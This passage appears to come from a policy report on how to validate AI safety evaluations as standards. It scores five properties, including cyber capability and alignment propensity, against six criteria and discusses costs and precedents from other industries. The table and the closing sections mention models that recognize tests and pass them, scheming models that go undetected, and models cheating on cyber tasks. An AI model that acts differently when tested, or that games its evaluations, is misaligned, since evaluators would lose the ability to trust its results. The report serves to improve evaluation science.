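The next table applies the six criteria to five properties. The entries are this report's own judgements, based on the evidence about each property, not published ratings.

| Criterion | Accuracy on a defined population | Robustness to small perturbations | Cyber capability | Biological uplift | Alignment propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined construct | Yes: the task and the right answers are known | Yes for images, but text has no agreed measure of a small change | Partly: the assumed attacker and budget vary | Partly: studies use different tasks and comparison groups | No, except for narrow behaviours such as stopping on command |
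| Validity | Yes, if the test cases resemble those in use | Yes for small changes, but not for robustness in general | Partly: puzzles leave out defenders who might notice | Partly: laboratory trials are direct, but nobody has validated the benchmarks against them | No: a model may pass because it recognizes the test |
| Known uncertainty | Yes: ordinary statistics apply | Partly: attacks give an upper limit, and proofs are hard to get for large models | Partly: sampling error is known, but missed capability is not | Partly: the intervals are known but very wide | No: nobody knows how often a scheming model would pass |
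| Reproducibility | Probably, with shared data and metrics | Probably, with a fixed set of attacks | Not shown: too few laboratories have compared results | Not shown: nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory trial | Not shown: no comparison between laboratories exists |
| Resistance to gaming | Yes, if the evaluators keep their data secret | No: developers can design for the fixed attacks | Partly: models cheat, but transcripts can reveal it | Partly: laboratory work is hard to fake, but question banks leak | No: training for the test can hide the problem |
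| Link to harm | Yes for uses where the cost of each error is agreed | No: real attackers can make other changes | Partly: some tasks resemble real attacks | Partly: it rests on expert judgement | No: the worst cases lie outside the tests |
| Strictest standard ready now | Threshold, for one use at a time | Test method, for images | Reporting rules | Reporting rules | Vocabulary, with reporting rules for narrow behaviours |

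The accuracy threshold is probably the most debatable entry. It assumes that a committee has already decided, for a single use such as melanoma apps, what the population is and how serious each type of error is relative to the others.

Cyber capability could reach the next stage fairly cheaply. Suppose six laboratories each gave three models five attempts at the 71 short tasks in the British institute's set. At about $10 a run, the cost would be

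6 × 3 × 5 × 71 × $10 = $63,900

plus staff time and the cost of the pilot. Repeating the $1.9 million biology trial at six sites would cost $11.4 million, and each site would need enough volunteers to get a clear result. A committee could therefore plan for a test method on cyberattacks well before one on biological uplift.

*Benchmark Readiness Level* puts cyber offence at level 4 of 9 and misaligned goals at level 2. These are rough placements in a draft, but they rank the two properties in the same order as the table.

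### Would these criteria have blocked useful standards?

Engineers rely on many tests that would fail a strict reading of the six criteria. According to NRMCA (2020), an American concrete industry association, the bias of most test methods for cement, aggregates and concrete can't be determined, because either no suitable reference material exists or the test is the only way to measure the property. ASTM allows a new method to go without reproducibility data for up to five years, and tells committees to run a study even if they can't find six laboratories.

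The OECD acknowledges that regulators accept many older toxicity tests that were never formally validated, and that its own guidelines rest largely on such tests. A commenter on *We need a science of evals* similarly argues that governments make policy on new viruses even though strict bounds are rarer in biology than in physics.

These examples are a good argument against requiring all six criteria for every standard, but a weaker one against matching the standard to the evidence. The concrete tests have known precision, so they qualify as test methods even without a figure for bias. The older toxicity tests were accepted after years of use, and a committee should count a long record as evidence too. AI safety tests rarely have a long record because developers replace them so quickly.

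Toxicologists now judge new tests against some of the older ones, so an early test can shape what counts as a good result long afterwards. A process that is too demanding has drawbacks too. According to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the OECD is revising its guidance after 20 years of experience, partly to clarify when a method is ready for validation and for a guideline.

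The bar can be lower for a provisional threshold that only adds safeguards, as the earlier calculation for weapons tests showed.

### Do models change too fast?

A critic could argue that validation is pointless because the models will have changed by the time it finishes. Perrier raises a related problem. Reliability normally means that repeated measurements of an unchanged object agree, but training and updates can change an AI system in ways nobody can see directly.

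Laboratories can solve part of this problem by recording the exact version they tested, but a company may still change a hosted model without notice. More importantly, a committee validates a method, not a single model. The face recognition programs of 2010 were very different from those of 1993, but evaluators could still count false matches in the same way. That is also why ASTM wants materials at several levels, since a method that works across a range is more likely to work on the next product within it.

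However, if laboratories validated a cyber test on models that solved between 20% and 60% of the tasks, they would know little about how it works for a model that solves 95%. A standard could require a smaller study whenever a new model falls outside the tested range or uses tools that the original study did not cover. A slow study also leaves less time to use the test. If a test becomes too easy after two years, a six-month study leaves 18 months of use, while an 18-month study leaves only six.

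The objection is strongest for alignment. A new model may recognize a test that older models did not, and then the old validation no longer applies, even if the questions, procedure and scores are the same. Until evaluators can reliably check whether a model recognizes a test, they would have to revalidate alignment tests for each new generation of models.
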